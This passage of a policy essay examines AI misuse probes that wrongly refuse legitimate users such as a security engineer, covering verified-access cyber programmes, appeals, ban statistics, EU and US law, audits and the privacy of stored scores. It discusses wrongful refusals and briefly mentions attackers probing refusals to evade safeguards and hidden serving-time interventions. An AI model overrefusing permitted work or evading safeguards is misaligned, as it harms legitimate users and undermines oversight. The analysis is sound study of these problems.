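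The risk that attackers will use feedback to evade a rule justifies only limited secrecy. Any visible refusal gives them most of that feedback, whatever the company publishes about the rule. The company could avoid this only by secretly altering the answer, and honest users may act on the altered answer. A company can therefore publish that a rule exists, what it covers and what it does, and notify everyone it affects, while keeping the threshold, the probe's weights and the training examples secret, though it has to accept some extra false positives in return. If naming the category would help attackers too much, the company can refuse without naming it, and the user still knows to look for help elsewhere.

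### Who gets an exemption

The engineer's other option is verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers for its newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
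| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

The engineer wants an exploit, so she needs Red Team Access, which she can't apply for herself. Her employer has to name its testing team and the team's lead, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of the team's skill and proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A company with a one-person security team may well fail. It could hire a testing firm instead, but that firm needs its own approval and a separate one for client work.

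An independent tester can get only Defense Access, however skilled and honest she is. People on the free plan can't join the program. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives grounds for excluding an organisation if Anthropic can't confirm its identity or if local authorities might compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, which a power company in another country may not welcome.

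OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, divides access in a similar way. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals for defensive work. Individuals can join if they are adults, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can't apply for it, though a few have access as an exception. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models, so verified individuals still face the standard safeguards there. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which an established firm can show more easily than a beginner.

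Approval doesn't remove every refusal in either programme. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work, and its cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. Life sciences organisations have a separate programme. At OpenAI, refusals aren't reduced until an administrator, and sometimes also the user, turns the reduction on.

These programmes can help users like the engineer, but they leave students, freelancers and small companies with the remaining false positives. Those users have the least influence over the company. The company should report error rates for verified and unverified users separately, because complaints from large customers may stop while other users are still wrongly refused.

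### How a wrongly blocked user can complain

For a single refused request, Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" button and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. That helps future users, but unlike an appeal, it doesn't lead to a decision about the refused request. OpenAI asks users to send its support desk the exact message, the model, the time, any request ID and a brief redacted description of the task. An engineer using a tool built by someone else may have none of these details.

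If Anthropic rejects an application for verified access, the applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. People who lose their accounts have a more formal way to contest the decision. Banned users can submit an appeal form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can use a "Request a review" button. Users can dispute warnings by email.

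Some users pay for wrong refusals. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those its biology and AI development classifiers stop, but not for cyber requests refused at that stage. It says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it chose the categories with few false positives. This reasoning is partly fair, but a biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier still pays for an answer she didn't get. A company that charges for refusals should refund the wrong ones.

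According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% a year earlier, when Anthropic overturned 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals.

These figures don't show what share of bans were wrong. The share would be about 0.4% if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 11%, or 1.2 million people, if users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The second figure is likely far too high, because many bans probably hit throwaway accounts whose owners never appeal. The totals also include bans for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and they don't separate automatic decisions from human ones. A company could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of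 unappealed bans.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

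A refusal triggered by a probe is automated, but a single refused answer probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A suspension that keeps the engineer from her work for a week might be. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers because staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Whether losing access to a chatbot is comparable remains untested. The right belongs to individuals, so her employer couldn't invoke it if the whole organisation lost access.

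In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in itself, because lenders drew strongly on the result. By similar reasoning, a suspension may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the reviewer confirms every flag. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and nobody knows yet whether judges would extend the ruling to a probe.

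Where Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that the company must explain intelligibly what procedure and principles it applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, so a company couldn't just send the engineer σ(w·x + b) and a few thousand weights. The court suggested that it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company could rerun her request with parts removed and tell her that it would have passed without the quoted attack code. This explanation is also useful to an attacker, but under the judgment, when a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court can examine the information and weigh the interests on both sides.

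### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, comes closer to what the engineer wants. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a hosting service must give reasons when it suspends an account, or all or part of its service, because information from the user is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement has to cover the facts, any use of automated means, the contract term concerned and the ways to seek redress. It must also be specific enough for the user to seek that redress effectively, so a statement that says only "Your score exceeded our threshold" is unlikely to qualify.

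It is unclear whether an AI model is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at its users' request. A saved conversation or a shared file may fit that description, but writing a new answer is a different activity. Anthropic maintains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. OpenAI, in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, includes ChatGPT itself among the covered services and says users can challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20, which deals with complaints. It also counts warnings as suspensions of service. The engineer may therefore find it easier to demand reasons from OpenAI than from Anthropic, though neither document establishes what the law requires after a single refusal.

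On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which put it under the DSA's strictest supervision. The classification had been disputed because ChatGPT composes answers instead of only listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that classification should depend on a service's function, and the Commission took much the same view. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to fundamental rights and undergoing annual independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

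An auditor could treat wrongful refusals as a risk to users' freedom of information. But no one has tested whether a search engine's duties extend to a probe that stops an answer involving no search. ChatGPT's new status also doesn't make it a hosting service, so the question about Article 17 remains open. Claude isn't in the same position, since Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* puts the company's EU users well below the threshold of 45 million a month for the six months to October 2025.

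### The AI Act and American state laws

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people can understand, override and stop a system, but it covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some in hiring, education and policing, but not a misuse filter on a general chatbot. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, depends on the same list, so it doesn't cover the filter's decisions either. Both articles could apply if a customer builds the chatbot into a hiring tool and the filter affects how the tool treats applicants.

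Article 55 does apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These developers have to test their models against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A probe can be part of that work, so Article 55 gives developers a reason to install one. It does not give the engineer a right to an explanation or an appeal.

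American state laws on frontier developers have a similar emphasis. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 addresses audits. An audit of safety commitments is more likely to expose a probe that misses attacks than one that blocks too many engineers. It would catch wrongful refusals like hers only if the developer had committed to limiting them or the auditor had to look for them. How such audits would treat an internal signal is untested. For now, an engineer in the United States depends mostly on the company's terms of service.

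### What an outside auditor would need to see

An auditor who receives only an average error rate can check little beyond the company's arithmetic. To judge whether the decisions were sound, the auditor would need:

- every version of the harm definition, the labelling instructions and the threshold, with dates and the names of those who approved them
- for a sample of decisions, the text, the versions of the model and probe, the score, the result of any second check, the consequence and the notice the user saw
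- a sample of unflagged exchanges, with proof that the check ran on them
- all exemptions, including the company's own internal accounts
- complaints and appeals, their outcomes and what the company changed afterwards
- the configuration of the serving software, including every rule that alters prompts, weights or activations

The auditor has to choose the samples, since a company could otherwise pick its best month. With the text and the exact versions, the auditor can rerun the probe and check that it produces the recorded score. Small differences are normal because of how GPUs process batches, but a request that scores 0.77 in the log and 0.3 in the rerun needs an explanation.

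Sampling can't rule out the hidden interventions that Forethought describes, because a rule that alters very few answers will rarely show up in a random sample. The auditor therefore also needs the configuration, and should check that it matches what runs on the servers. The auditor should also send test requests from ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's.

### Keeping scores about people

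These records create a privacy problem. Suppose the company stores each score with the user's account. When harmful requests are rare, most flags are false alarms, so most people with a flag on file would look suspicious for no good reason. The harm is limited while the record stays with a trained reviewer, but it could be much greater if the company used old flags to judge new requests or gave them to the police.

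Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on its Opus models partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". It doesn't specify them, so the engineer can't tell whether past refusals count against her. Using her history could spare her some false alarms if it showed years of ordinary work, but it could also make one mistaken flag lead to another. A company that uses such signals should at least tell users whether they include earlier flags.

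Under the GDPR, an assessment of an identifiable person generally counts as personal data, so she could ask for a copy and have anything inaccurate corrected. A score is awkward to correct because the probe did compute 0.77, and she disputes only the suspicion that the company attached to it. If she wins an appeal, the company should delete the flag from her account and keep the case, without her name, as a test example.

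Storing the activations themselves would be worse for privacy and would add little. They have to contain enough of the conversation for the model to continue it, so removing a name doesn't make them anonymous. They also take up much more space than the text. At one layer of a small model with 4,096 numbers per token, a conversation of 2,000 tokens takes about 16 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much as the text. The company can recompute the activations from the text when needed, but then it has to keep the text, at least for flagged exchanges until the time for an appeal has passed and for a random sample that auditors can use.

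Verified users give up more privacy. By default, Anthropic's cyber programme requires the company to retain participants' data and allows people to review automated flags. There is an exception for organisations already exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention either. To get fewer refusals, the engineer's employer may have to let an AI company store descriptions of unpatched flaws in the employer's server.
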